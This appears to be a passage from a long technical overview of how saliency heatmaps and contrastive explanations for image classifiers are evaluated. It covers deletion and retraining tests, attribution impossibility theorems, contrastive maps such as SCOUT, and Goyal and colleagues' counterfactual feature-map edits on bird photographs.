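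They also found that another kind of test reverses the ranking. In 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 patches that each map scored highest. Blurring the patches chosen by guided backpropagation lowered the network's output more than blurring those chosen by plain or integrated gradients. The same was true of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. Several of the researchers had helped invent LRP, which does poorly on the randomisation test, so they had a stake in the outcome, though this doesn't affect their proof about noise. They accept the randomisation test for checking whether resetting the network affects a map at all, but not for ranking the methods that pass.

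Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two repairs, which they develop further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One reduces the influence of noise by sampling. The other resets the whole network once and measures whether the map becomes more complex, rather than comparing maps with each other. Complexity should rise if the order in the original map came from learned weights. A map of random dots is already about as disordered as it can be, so its complexity should rise little. They report that both variants are more reliable than the original test.

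### Deleting pixels in order of importance

The deletion test alters the image and leaves the network unchanged. It removes pixels in order of their heatmap score, highest first, and runs the network after each removal until no pixels are left. The probability of the predicted class is then plotted against the share of pixels removed. The area under this curve is the average probability, and a small area means that the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is better.

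Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, ran both tests on 200 photographs of hand signs, replacing pixels with blurred ones:

| Order of pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

Grad-CAM found pixels that mattered to this network. But even removing pixels in random order lowers the average probability to 21% (the random row), so an area of 0.110 is much weaker evidence than it would seem without that comparison.

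(Ahmed and Syfullah also report the 97% fall in confidence for Grad-CAM++ described earlier. The figure for Grad-CAM was 54%. Both come from a measure called average drop, which Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues decline to use because other researchers have identified a flaw in it. The deletion and insertion areas are better evidence, and they favour Grad-CAM too.)

The main objection to deletion is that it can't show whether the probability collapsed because the network relied on the hidden pixels or because the half-erased photograph disrupted the classification. The same objection applies to any test that hides pixels.

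The shape of the map can also affect the score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared two versions of their own method on brain scans. The version with finer detail had a worse deletion area (0.510 against 0.453), but the insertion areas were almost identical. They argue that removing scattered pixels damages a picture less coherently than removing one solid patch, and that deletion is least reliable on medical scans, where the altered images are furthest from the training data. The disadvantage disappeared on everyday photographs. The argument is reasonable, but it also explains away a poor score for the version they recommend for small tumours.

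### Retraining and gentler replacement

Hooker and colleagues' test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), removes the pixels that the heatmaps score highest, say the top 30%, from every training and test image. It then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy should mean that those pixels carried information about the class. Hooker and colleagues found that several popular methods did about as well as a random ranking. However, *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that accuracy fell steeply when its own masking methods chose the pixels to remove.

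The drawback of retraining is that ROAR tests a different network from the one that needs explaining. Suppose the original network relied entirely on the auklet's beak, and a faithful map highlighted the beak. Once the beaks are removed, the new network can learn to use the crest and stay accurate, so the faithful map gets a bad score. ROAR therefore measures how much information the removed pixels held that the rest of the image could not supply. It also takes a lot of computation, because each method needs a new round of training for each share of pixels removed.

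If a method always cuts out the beak neatly, the new network can also recognise the bird from the shape of the hole. Rong and colleagues designed ROAD (Remove and Debias) to make this harder. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the edges of the hole less visible. The filled images are also closer to normal ones, so ROAD can test the original network without retraining it. ROAD still has the difficulties that come with any choice of fill.

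That choice can determine the result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tests heatmaps for a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. The study deletes patches in four ways. Two replace them with values far darker or far brighter than any in the scans, and a third uses the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer skip the patches, so no replacement value is needed. The deletion areas below are for a random deletion order and three of the heatmap methods. One, Gradient Attention Rollout, traces how the transformer passes information between patches and weights the result by gradients.

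| Order of patches | Far too dark | Darkest value in scan | Far too bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

With the far-too-dark fill, none of these maps appears much better than chance, and HiResCAM appears slightly worse than chance. With attention masking, all three are clearly better than chance. The study attributes the first result to the fill making the images so strange, and disrupting the network so much, that it hardly matters which patches are removed first. The two leading methods also swap places between columns, but this means little because their confidence intervals overlap.

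A ranking of heatmap methods on one network may not hold on another. HiResCAM avoids the averaging that can make Grad-CAM highlight irrelevant cells, and it had a better average than Grad-CAM in Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' deletion test on brain scans, but it did much worse than Grad-CAM on this transformer.

The breast MRI study also compared Grad-CAM with transformer methods that display only the attention between patches. Those methods give the same map for every class, while Grad-CAM gives a map for one class. To make the comparison fairer, the study averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, using gradients without their signs. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion area then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, near the 0.512 of a random order, while the attention-only methods scored about 0.41. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage on this network therefore came from information about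 which class the map was for. The network was only 57% accurate, but the result still matters because a map can be faithful to an inaccurate network.

### Images with a known answer

All of these tests are needed because researchers don't know which pixels a network used. They often use the object's location as a substitute. In the pointing game, a map scores a point if its hottest pixel falls inside the box or outline that a person drew around the object.

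This tests plausibility. It penalises faithful maps of networks that rely on the background and rewards unfaithful maps that always highlight the largest object. The second problem occurred with LayerCAM. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' comparison on the brain scans, LayerCAM was better than every other existing method at placing its hottest point inside the tumour, yet its map barely changed when they reset the classifying layers.

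The first problem may appear in the same data. Gliomas and meningiomas, two kinds of brain tumour, took up similar shares of the scans. For meningiomas, the tumour received 4.2 times as much heat as an even spread would give it, but for gliomas only 1.7 times. Meningiomas have sharp margins, whereas gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling outside the outline doctors draw. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest the network may use those changes. If so, some of the heat outside the outline is correct. They did not test this by removing the swelling, so the maps might instead be worse for gliomas.

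A better approach is to build the pictures so that only one part of each picture can determine the label, as Yona and Greenfeld did by adding shapes to digits. A network can name the shape 99% of the time only if it uses the shape, so a map that highlights the digit is wrong. Their pairs of photographs give a weaker guarantee, because the network was right only about 77% of the time on them and could have used the wrong photograph in some of the cases it got wrong.

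CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek, applies the same idea to computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The network answers a question about the scene, such as the colour of a particular object, and the heatmap should fall on that object. The test still relies on the assumption that a network that answers correctly must be using the object and not, say, its shadow.

FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, depends less on this assumption. It consists of cartoon birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails, with a different combination for each species. Software can redraw a bird without its beak and show whatever was behind it, so there is no hole to fill. The change in the network's output shows how much the network relied on the beak, and researchers can compare this with how strongly the heatmap highlights it. Of these tests, FunnyBirds comes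 closest to measuring faithfulness directly. However, a method could do well on cartoon birds and badly on photographs, where parts overlap, lighting varies and nobody has a list of everything a network might use.

### What theory rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a common way of reading some heatmaps is unsafe, so no test is needed to show this. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, each pixel gets the score that its own function would give it.

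Suppose someone wants to know whether making a pixel in the auklet's beak slightly more orange would raise or lower the score for "Crested Auklet". They have only the heatmap. Call the worst-case chance of answering correctly when the truth is "raise" the specificity, and the worst-case chance when the truth is "lower" the sensitivity. The theorem says that, for any rule they might use to read the map,

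$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Someone who ignores the map and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which adds up to 1, so using the map is not guaranteed to be better than guessing. The same is true when the question is whether the output responds to the pixel at all.

An example with a single pixel shows why. Let its orangeness run from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 0.8 in the photograph. Network A's output climbs steadily from 0.1 at the baseline to 0.6 at 0.8, and keeps climbing. Network B's output also starts at 0.1, but climbs to 0.9 halfway along and then falls, passing 0.6 at 0.8. By completeness, the pixel's score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in both networks, but a little more orange raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. A third network's output could be flat near an orangeness of 0.8 and still give the pixel a score of 0.5. A fourth network's output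 could start at 0.6, dip, and climb steeply back through 0.6 at 0.8. The pixel's score would then be zero, although the output is very sensitive to it.

Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to place this example inside a model with any number of pixels. They also assume that the baseline includes values outside the small range of changes the person is asking about, so that the function has room to bend in between. Their second assumption is that the class of possible models contains functions with such bends. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this assumption because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces.

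A score of 0.5 correctly measures how much the output rose between the baseline and the photograph, but it doesn't answer counterfactual questions about small changes to the photograph. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and concluded from SHAP-type scores near zero that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The scores alone don't support that conclusion.

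The theorem covers the worst case, and real training may rarely produce such networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three standard sets of small images. For a sample of pixels, they changed the value by up to a tenth of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and how much it varied. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted these changes about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and LIME also did about as well as guessing on images, but sometimes did much better on simple tables of data. The experiment treats each pixel separately, while people usually read heatmaps by region, so it is stronger evidence against reading single pixels than against using a heatmap to find a region such as a beak. The theorem, however, also applies to groups of pixels.

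*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate limit. When features are collinear (they vary together), no method can rank them all in a way that is both faithful and stable across retraining runs. If every auklet in the training data has both an orange beak and a crest, one training run may produce a network that relies on the beak, and another may produce an equally accurate one that relies on the crest. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two networks. A heatmap may therefore change after retraining even though the method that made it is working properly.

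The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover Grad-CAM, occlusion or RISE, because they are not complete in the sense it requires, but that does not guarantee that they work. Some questions can still be answered reliably. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a sufficiently small change to one pixel, the plain gradient correctly shows whether the output responds. For larger changes, the reliable method is to make the change and run the network, many times if necessary.

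Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many times. Suppose the question is whether changing a pixel by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and that the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the pixel. With $n$ randomly chosen changes, the test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

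With $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, five runs detect an effect 92% of the time. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can change together. For ten pixels, such as a small watermark on an X-ray, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, at least twice as many as a RISE map of the whole image takes.

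## Explaining why one class and not another

Heatmaps for two similar bird species tend to cover the same parts of the bird. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, give the example of a black-footed albatross that a network mistook for a northern fulmar, with probabilities of 73% for the fulmar and 22% for the albatross. The Grad-CAM maps for both classes covered the bird. Wang and Wang then blurred every part of the image that the albatross map did not show as evidence for the albatross. The albatross's probability fell below 5%, when it should have risen.

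Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how common such overlap is. For photographs that a network had classified correctly, they made one map for its top class and another for its second choice, then compared the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in each. On three of four networks, they found no evidence that Grad-CAM's typical overlap was below half. On the fourth, DenseNet-201, the maps clearly differed, but not when computed from a slightly later layer.

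The maps for two classes can overlap without being wrong, since a network may use the beak to score both auklets and cormorants. Low overlap is weak evidence that the maps are right, because maps of random dots would easily pass both this test and the randomisation test.

### The difference between two scores

Suppose the feature map has only four cells, and each logit is the sum of the evidence in them:

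| Cell | Evidence for auklet | Evidence for cormorant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Head | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Wing | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (logit) | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The auklet's map peaks on the wing, although the wing contributes equally to the cormorant's score. Subtracting the cormorant's map from the auklet's cancels the wing and leaves the beak. If these are the only two classes, the softmax probability depends only on the difference between their total scores. Here the auklet's total is 3 higher, so its probability is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 95%.

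Setpal and Liu (2026) prove this for any number of classes in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*. If each class's map sums to that class's logit, adding the same pattern to every map leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 10 to the background cell in both birds' maps would make both maps peak on the background, but the auklet's probability would still be 95%. A map for one class can therefore contain many high values that have no effect on the label.

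Subtracting one class's map from the other's removes whatever they share. Setpal and Liu do this with HiResCAM, because its cells add up exactly to the logit in networks that end in a single linear layer. Writing $H^c_{ij}$ for the heat of cell $(i,j)$ in the map for class $c$, and leaving out constants,

$$z_c - z_{c'} = \sum_{i,j}\big(H^c_{ij} - H^{c'}_{ij}\big)$$

*DiffGradCAM*, a contrastive version of Grad-CAM, starts from the same difference. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) replaces the single logit in the Grad-CAM formula with $z_c - z_{c'}$. Setpal and Liu object that Grad-CAM's cells don't add up to the logit, so the result has no exact connection to the prediction. (In the networks that CAM was made for, the two methods agree if Grad-CAM leaves out its final ReLU. A contrastive map should leave it out anyway, because the negative values mark evidence for the target class.)

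The same subtraction works on vision transformers. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a picture of a dog and a cat, for which the network gives logits of 8.14 for basenji, a dog breed, and 7.59 for Siamese cat. The method divides this 0.55 difference among the picture's 196 patches. Keeping the top 2% of patches, about four, and replacing the rest with patches from an image that favours neither class was enough to make basenji the top label. However, this is only one picture, and the method is trained to optimise almost exactly this measure.

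Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divide one class's lead over another among visual concepts instead of image regions, using concepts extracted automatically from the network. They distinguish concepts that affect both classes alike, concepts that affect only one, and concepts that favour one class and count against the other. This helps to answer whether a highlighted beak mattered for its colour or its shape, provided that people can tell what each concept represents.

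### Choosing the other class

Changing the target class can change a contrastive map completely or hardly at all. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) computed maps for a photograph that a network had labelled "bull mastiff". They used as targets each of the other 999 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For most of these classes, such as golf ball and minibus, the map was the same and highlighted the dog's face. For the boxer, a similar breed, it highlighted the snout.

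The method treats the target class as if it were the correct label, computes the gradient that training would use to correct the network, and puts this gradient into Grad-CAM. When the network is very confident, this is almost the same as using the difference between the logits of the predicted and target classes, apart from its sign. When the target was the predicted class itself, dog, the map highlighted a cat elsewhere in the picture, which was keeping the network from being fully certain about the dog.

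Asking why an image was classified as a bull mastiff and not a golf ball amounts to asking why it was classified as a dog. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* calls the answer a group-level explanation and distinguishes it from an explanation of what sets one breed apart. Someone who picks a distant target class will get a group-level explanation even if they didn't want one.

If the user doesn't name a target class, the software has to choose. It can subtract the map of the strongest competitor, but then the maps for the top two classes are exact negatives of each other and the third class plays no part. It can subtract the average map of all the other classes, but Wang and Wang found that with 200 bird species this left Grad-CAM's maps almost unchanged. They propose a weighted average that gives more weight to stronger competitors:

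$$M^c_{\text{weighted}} = M^c - \sum_{s \neq c} \alpha_s M^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}}$$

With the earlier logits of 6 for the auklet, 4 for the cormorant and 1 for the gull, the cormorant's map gets a weight of 95% and the gull's gets 5%.

Wang and Wang prove that, for most gradient methods, the weighted map is the same as a map explaining the class's probability instead of its logit, up to a scaling factor. Raising the auklet's logit raises its probability $p_c$ at the rate $p_c(1-p_c)$, while raising another class's logit lowers it at the rate $p_c\,p_s$. Dividing the second rate by the first gives $p_s/(1-p_c)$, which equals $\alpha_s$. The weighted map therefore takes only one backward pass, however many classes there are. A method such as RISE, which tracks the probability, also already compares a class with all its competitors at once. Wang and Wang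 complain that researchers and popular software often confuse logit maps with probability maps.

*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) chooses the target class by estimating what the user doubts. Suppose a network labels a picture "woman". A user who trusts the network to recognise people, but not to tell women from men, is told why the label wasn't "man", while a user who doubts that it can recognise people at all is told why the label wasn't "deer".

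### Whether the difference is faithful

Wang and Wang tested their maps by keeping only the parts of a photograph that counted in favour of a class, blurring the rest, and running the network again. They measured the class's share of the probability that the top two classes had between them. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test on the same set of bird photographs with their own code:

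| Class whose evidence was kept | Share before blurring | Share with Grad-CAM | Share with weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class (Wang and Wang) | 71% | 75% | 85% |
| Top class (Eriksson and colleagues) | 71% | 75% | 86% |
| Second class (Wang and Wang) | 29% | 41% | 78% |
| Second class (Eriksson and colleagues) | 29% | 46% | 76% |

Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the numerical results well, but they could not make their heatmaps look like the published ones, probably because the original paper did not describe how to draw them. They also had to correct one of its equations.

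The measure favours weighted contrast because it tracks the same competition between classes that the weighted map is computed from. That is fair if the user is asking about this competition. Williamson and colleagues used a less favourable measure, the fall in the predicted class's probability after hiding the hottest 5% of pixels. Their contrastive method removes the part of a class's gradient that points in the same direction as the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with it. Its maps for the top two classes were clearly different on all four networks, but hiding the regions they marked usually lowered the probability no more than hiding those marked by ordinary methods. On VGG-19, an older convolutional network, the probability fell by 13 percentage points, compared with 15 for both LayerCAM and Score-CAM.

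In the four-cell example, hiding the wing lowers both birds' logits by 5, so the auklet still leads the cormorant by 3. But if a third class has a logit of 8 that doesn't depend on the wing, it now beats the auklet, whose logit has fallen to 7. The wing can therefore determine whether the image is labelled "auklet" even though it has no effect on the choice between auklet and cormorant.

Subtraction can also magnify errors. Suppose a heatmap method wrongly moves half of the beak's evidence for the auklet to the background, so that the auklet's map has the values 1.5, 4, 5 and 1.5, while the cormorant's map is correct. The misplaced 1.5 is an eighth of the auklet's total, but it is half of the difference map, where the beak and the background each have 1.5. Subtraction does cancel errors that appear equally in both maps, but it cancels everything if the method ignores the class. Eigen-CAM,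 for example, gives every class the same map, so its difference map would be blank.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to contrastive explanations. Subtracting one class's integrated-gradients map from another's gives the integrated-gradients map of the difference between the two class scores, so the result cannot reliably show whether a small change to the beak would widen or narrow that difference.

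### What is present and what is missing

An image's label can depend on what the image lacks. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, give the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills suggests flu. Borrowing terms from medicine, they define a pertinent positive as a minimal part of the input that is enough to produce the label. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the label, so its absence helps to explain the classification.

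They compute both by optimisation. For a handwritten digit $x$ in white ink on black, the pertinent negative is the extra ink $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \eta \max\Big\{z_c(x+\delta) - \max_{k \neq c} z_k(x+\delta),\, -\kappa\Big\} + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\big\|x+\delta-\text{AE}(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\delta$ may only add ink to the background. The first term falls as another class catches up with the predicted class $c$, and stops falling once the other class leads by $\kappa$. The next two terms keep the added ink sparse and faint. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds ordinary digits well and strange patterns badly, so this term discourages the invisible speckle of adversarial examples. The constants $\eta$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. The software tries nine values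 of $\eta$, with 1,000 steps of optimisation for each.

For the pertinent positive, $\delta$ is instead the part of the existing ink to keep, and it is the network's only input. The first term becomes $\eta\max\{\max_{k \neq c} z_k(\delta) - z_c(\delta), -\kappa\}$, which falls until the kept ink alone produces the original label.

For one handwritten 3, the pertinent positive looked like a thinner 3, and the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. For a 4, the pertinent negative was a line that would have made it a 9. An ordinary heatmap could not have shown these missing lines, because it cannot draw strokes that aren't in the image.

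Dhurandhar and colleagues report that every pertinent positive kept the original label and every pertinent negative changed it. This is expected, because the search accepts only solutions that do so. Still, each explanation has been checked against the network's output, which is not true of most heatmaps. Other strokes might also have changed the label, so one pertinent negative does not fully describe what was missing.

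The inner maximum runs over all the other classes, so the search ends at whichever class is easiest to reach, not one the user chooses. To ask specifically about a 5, the user would replace that maximum with the logit for 5.

Photographs are harder because they have no obvious "ink". Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as the background. Much of a dark auklet on dark water would then count as absent, as it would with a black baseline. Akula and colleagues search for the smallest set of visual features, rather than pixels, to add or remove. For example, they explain that an animal is a goat and not a sheep because it has a beard and horns and lacks wool.

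### SCOUT

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, multiply maps instead of subtracting them. They argue that maps for similar classes are too blurry for a direct comparison to pick out small differences, so they add a third map, which marks the regions that make the classifier confident. The heat of each cell is

$$d_{ij} = a_{ij}(c)\;\cdot\;\big(\max a(c') - a_{ij}(c')\big)\;\cdot\;a_{ij}(s)$$

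where $a(c)$ is the map for the predicted class, $a(c')$ is the map for the target class, and $a(s)$ is the map for a confidence score $s$. The middle factor turns the target class's map upside down. A cell is therefore hot only if it counts strongly towards the predicted class, counts little towards the target class, and raises confidence.

In the four-cell example, the cormorant's map of 0, 4, 5 and 0 becomes 5, 1, 0 and 5. Multiplying it by the auklet's map gives 15 for the beak, 4 for the head and 0 for the wing and the background. The head still gets a 4 although it doesn't favour either bird. If the confidence map has 0.9 for the beak and 0.2 for the head, multiplying by it reduces their values to 13.5 and 0.8.

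Wang and Vasconcelos tried three confidence scores. One is the highest class probability, which is the predicted class's probability, so its map is identical to the first map and including it only squares the first factor. Another measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread over all the classes. The third, which worked best, comes from a separate network that they trained alongside the classifier to predict which images are difficult. With that score, part of the explanation describes a different network from the one that chose the label.

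SCOUT produces a pair of regions by repeating the calculation on a distractor image, a real photograph of the target class, with the classes reversed. It keeps only the highest-scoring cells in each picture. For a Laysan albatross and a sooty albatross, it highlighted the throat and bill in both photographs. The Laysan has a white throat and a yellow bill, while both are black in the sooty. SCOUT never runs the network on an edited picture, so the pair doesn't show whether exchanging these regions would change the label.

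Wang and Vasconcelos evaluated the regions automatically on photographs of 200 bird species, in which people had marked 15 body parts and described their colours and shapes. For each pair of species, a part counted as a correct answer if its descriptions differed enough between the two. They simulated beginners by choosing the target class at random, and experts by using the label that a smaller, weaker network gave the photograph, which tends to be a similar species. They compared SCOUT with the method of Goyal and colleagues, which searches exhaustively for regions to exchange between photographs:

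| Measure | Search, VGG-16 | SCOUT, VGG-16 | Search, ResNet-50 | SCOUT, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, random target class | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Precision, similar target class | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Images per second | 0.02 | 26.5 | 1.13 | 78.5 |

SCOUT is more than 1,000 times faster than the search on VGG-16 and more than 50 times faster on ResNet-50. It needs only a few backward passes, while the search has to compare cells across the two photographs.

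The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret. The answer key includes 80% of all combinations of a part and two species, so when the target class is random, a region on a randomly chosen part would presumably be right about 80% of the time. The figures for similar species are more informative, and SCOUT's lead is small there. On ResNet-50, SCOUT's paired regions were also no better at matching the same body parts than those from the search.

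More importantly, the answer key records how people describe the difference between two species, so the test, like the pointing game, measures plausibility.

### Examples and sentences

A simpler way to explain a contrast is to show the training photographs nearest to the query image, one from the predicted class and one from the target class. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) discusses the closest real case with a different label, or "nearest unlike neighbour". A real case can't be an adversarial example, but it may be too different from the original to explain much. The paper cites psychological arguments that a good counterfactual should differ in no more than two features. The nearest cormorant photograph will usually differ from the auklet photograph in pose, lighting and background as well as in the beak, and the viewer has to guess which difference mattered. If distance is measured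 using the network's late-layer values, the photographs chosen are at least ones that the network represents similarly.

*DiffCAM* (2025) uses a heatmap to show how the query image differs from a reference group, such as all the photographs in the target class. Because it compares the image with actual examples instead of looking for the quickest way to change the label, it may highlight some real differences that the network's last layer ignores.

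A contrast can also be written as a sentence, such as "This is not a Bobolink because it does not have a yellow nape," from *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018). They chose the target class by finding the photograph of another species nearest to the query image, as measured in a late layer of a network. A language model trained on people's descriptions of birds then generated sentences about the target class, and software extracted phrases such as "yellow nape" from them. A separate model scored how well each phrase matched the query image, and rules turned the worst match into a negative sentence.

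To check the results, Hendricks and colleagues counted how often a supposedly missing feature appeared in people's descriptions of the same photograph. It did so 16% of the time when they picked phrases at random and 7% of the time with their best scoring model. Most of the sentences were therefore probably true of the bird, but this does not show that they describe how the classifier made its decision. Hendricks and colleagues state that the text is "not meant to reflect the internal reasoning process of the neural network". For example, a sentence saying that the bird lacks a yellow nape would be true even if the network had classified the bird by the branch it was sitting on.

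## Replacing regions with those of another image: Goyal et al. and their successors

Goyal and colleagues test each candidate explanation on the classifier itself. They copy part of the feature map of a real cormorant photograph into the feature map of the auklet photograph, run the remaining layers, and record the cormorant's new probability. The explanation is the pair of regions that raises this probability most.

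### The edit and the search

The method splits the network in two at an inner layer. The first part, $f$, turns an image into a feature map of $h \times w$ cells, each holding $d$ numbers. The second part, $g$, turns a feature map into the logarithm of each class's probability. For a query image $I$, the network's output is $g(f(I))$. Goyal and colleagues split the network after the last convolutional layer, although any convolutional layer would work. In their bird classifier, a VGG-16 network, $f$ produces a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 512 numbers each, and $g$ consists of the few layers that follow.

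Mixing the feature map of the query image with that of a distractor image $I'$, which the network labels as the target class, gives

$$f(I^*) = (1 - \mathbf{a}) \circ f(I) + \mathbf{a} \circ P f(I')$$

Here each feature map is a list of $hw$ cells. The permutation matrix $P$ reorders the distractor image's cells and can move any of them to any position. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ has one entry per cell, either 0 or 1, and $\circ$ multiplies each cell by its entry. The auklet's cell stays where the entry is 0, and is replaced where the entry is 1 by the cormorant cell that $P$ has moved to that position.

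If every entry were 1, the result would simply be the cormorant's feature map. The label would change, but nobody would learn anything about the auklet. Goyal and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number of replacements that changes the label, which they call the minimum-edit counterfactual problem:

$$\min_{P,\,\mathbf{a}} \|\mathbf{a}\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c' = \arg\max_k \, g_k\big(f(I^*)\big), \quad a_i \in \{0,1\}, \quad P \in \mathcal{P}$$

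where $\|\mathbf{a}\|_1$ counts the ones in $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all permutation matrices. This is the "nearest image with another label" again, with the number of replaced cells as the distance. In place of the condition that the image be realistic, every cell has to come from a real photograph.

Checking every possible combination of edits becomes impractical as the number of edits grows. On a 7 by 7 grid, a single edit can replace any of 49 cells with any of 49 others, which makes 2,401 candidates. For two edits, there are 1,176 pairs of cells to replace and 2,352 ways to fill each pair, which makes about 2.8 million candidates, and for three edits there are about 2 billion.

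Goyal and colleagues therefore use a greedy search. It tries all 2,401 single edits, keeps the one that gives the target class the highest probability, and then looks for the next best edit to the altered feature map. It stops when the target class overtakes the predicted class, though with 200 species, a third could in principle still be ahead of both. Seven edits take up to about 16,800 runs of $g$. This takes much less computation than running the whole network each time, because $f$ contains most of the layers and runs only once for each photograph.

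Goyal et al. also offer a faster approximation that finds each edit by gradient descent. It allows the entries of $\mathbf{a}$ to be fractions that add up to 1, and does the same for each row of $P$, so that a cell can temporarily blend several cormorant cells. A penalty then pushes the fractions towards 0 or 1. On the bird photographs, this continuous relaxation found the same solution as the exhaustive search in 80% of cases. On average, the target class's probability was 92% of what the exhaustive search achieved. The approximation would be most useful on finer grids, because a single edit on a 16 by 16 grid has 65,536 candidates.

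### Results on shapes, characters and birds

Goyal and colleagues first tried the method on SHAPES, a set of computer-drawn pictures for which they knew the right answer. Each picture is a 3 by 3 grid with a circle, square or triangle in one cell, and is labelled with the shape's name. To turn "circle" into "square", the search should replace the cell containing the circle with the cell containing the square. It did so every time, although only one of the 81 possible replacements is right. The test was easy because only the shape distinguishes the classes. The network also had only one convolutional layer, so each cell's features probably contained little information from outside that cell.

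On the other datasets, they counted the edits needed to change the label:

| Images | Network's accuracy | Grid | Average number of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.4% | 4 by 4 | 2.67 |
| Handwritten Sanskrit characters (Omniglot) | 66.8% | 4 by 4 | 1.46 |
| Birds (CUB), random target class | 79.4% | 7 by 7 | 7.4 |
| Birds (CUB), similar target class | 79.4% | 7 by 7 | 5.3 |

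The counts are hard to compare across datasets because the small grid has 16 cells and the large one has 49. The share of cells that had to be replaced was about 17% for the digits, 9% for the characters, and 15% or 11% for the birds. The low figure for the characters may partly reflect a weak classifier, since a network that is often wrong probably favors its predicted class by only a small margin, which is easy to overturn.

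Many of the edits make sense to a person. The first edit in turning a 3 into a 5 replaced the upper curve of the 3 with the horizontal stroke of a 5. Among the birds, the search picked out head plumage, yellow spots on a wing and the texture of wing feathers. The search can also help explain mistakes. The network labelled one red-winged blackbird a bronzed cowbird, probably because the red patch on its wing was hardly visible. When Goyal and colleagues set the correct species as the target, the search copied a red patch from another photograph.

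CUB, the collection of bird photographs on which Wang and Vasconcelos tested SCOUT, includes marked body parts and an outline of each bird. The search chose regions inside the bird 97% of the time. The chosen regions were near a marked part 75% of the time in the query image and 80% in the distractor image. Like the pointing game, these figures measure plausibility. If a network relied on the water around an auklet, its edits should fall outside the bird.

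The first edit depends much more on the target species than on which photograph represents it, as it should in a contrastive explanation. When Goyal and colleagues used a different photograph of the same target species, the search replaced the same cell of the query image 78% of the time, compared with 42% when they used a different target species. Two cells picked at random would agree only about 2% of the time, so 42% is still high. Often a single cell is the best one to replace whatever the target species is, presumably because it holds much of the evidence for the predicted class.

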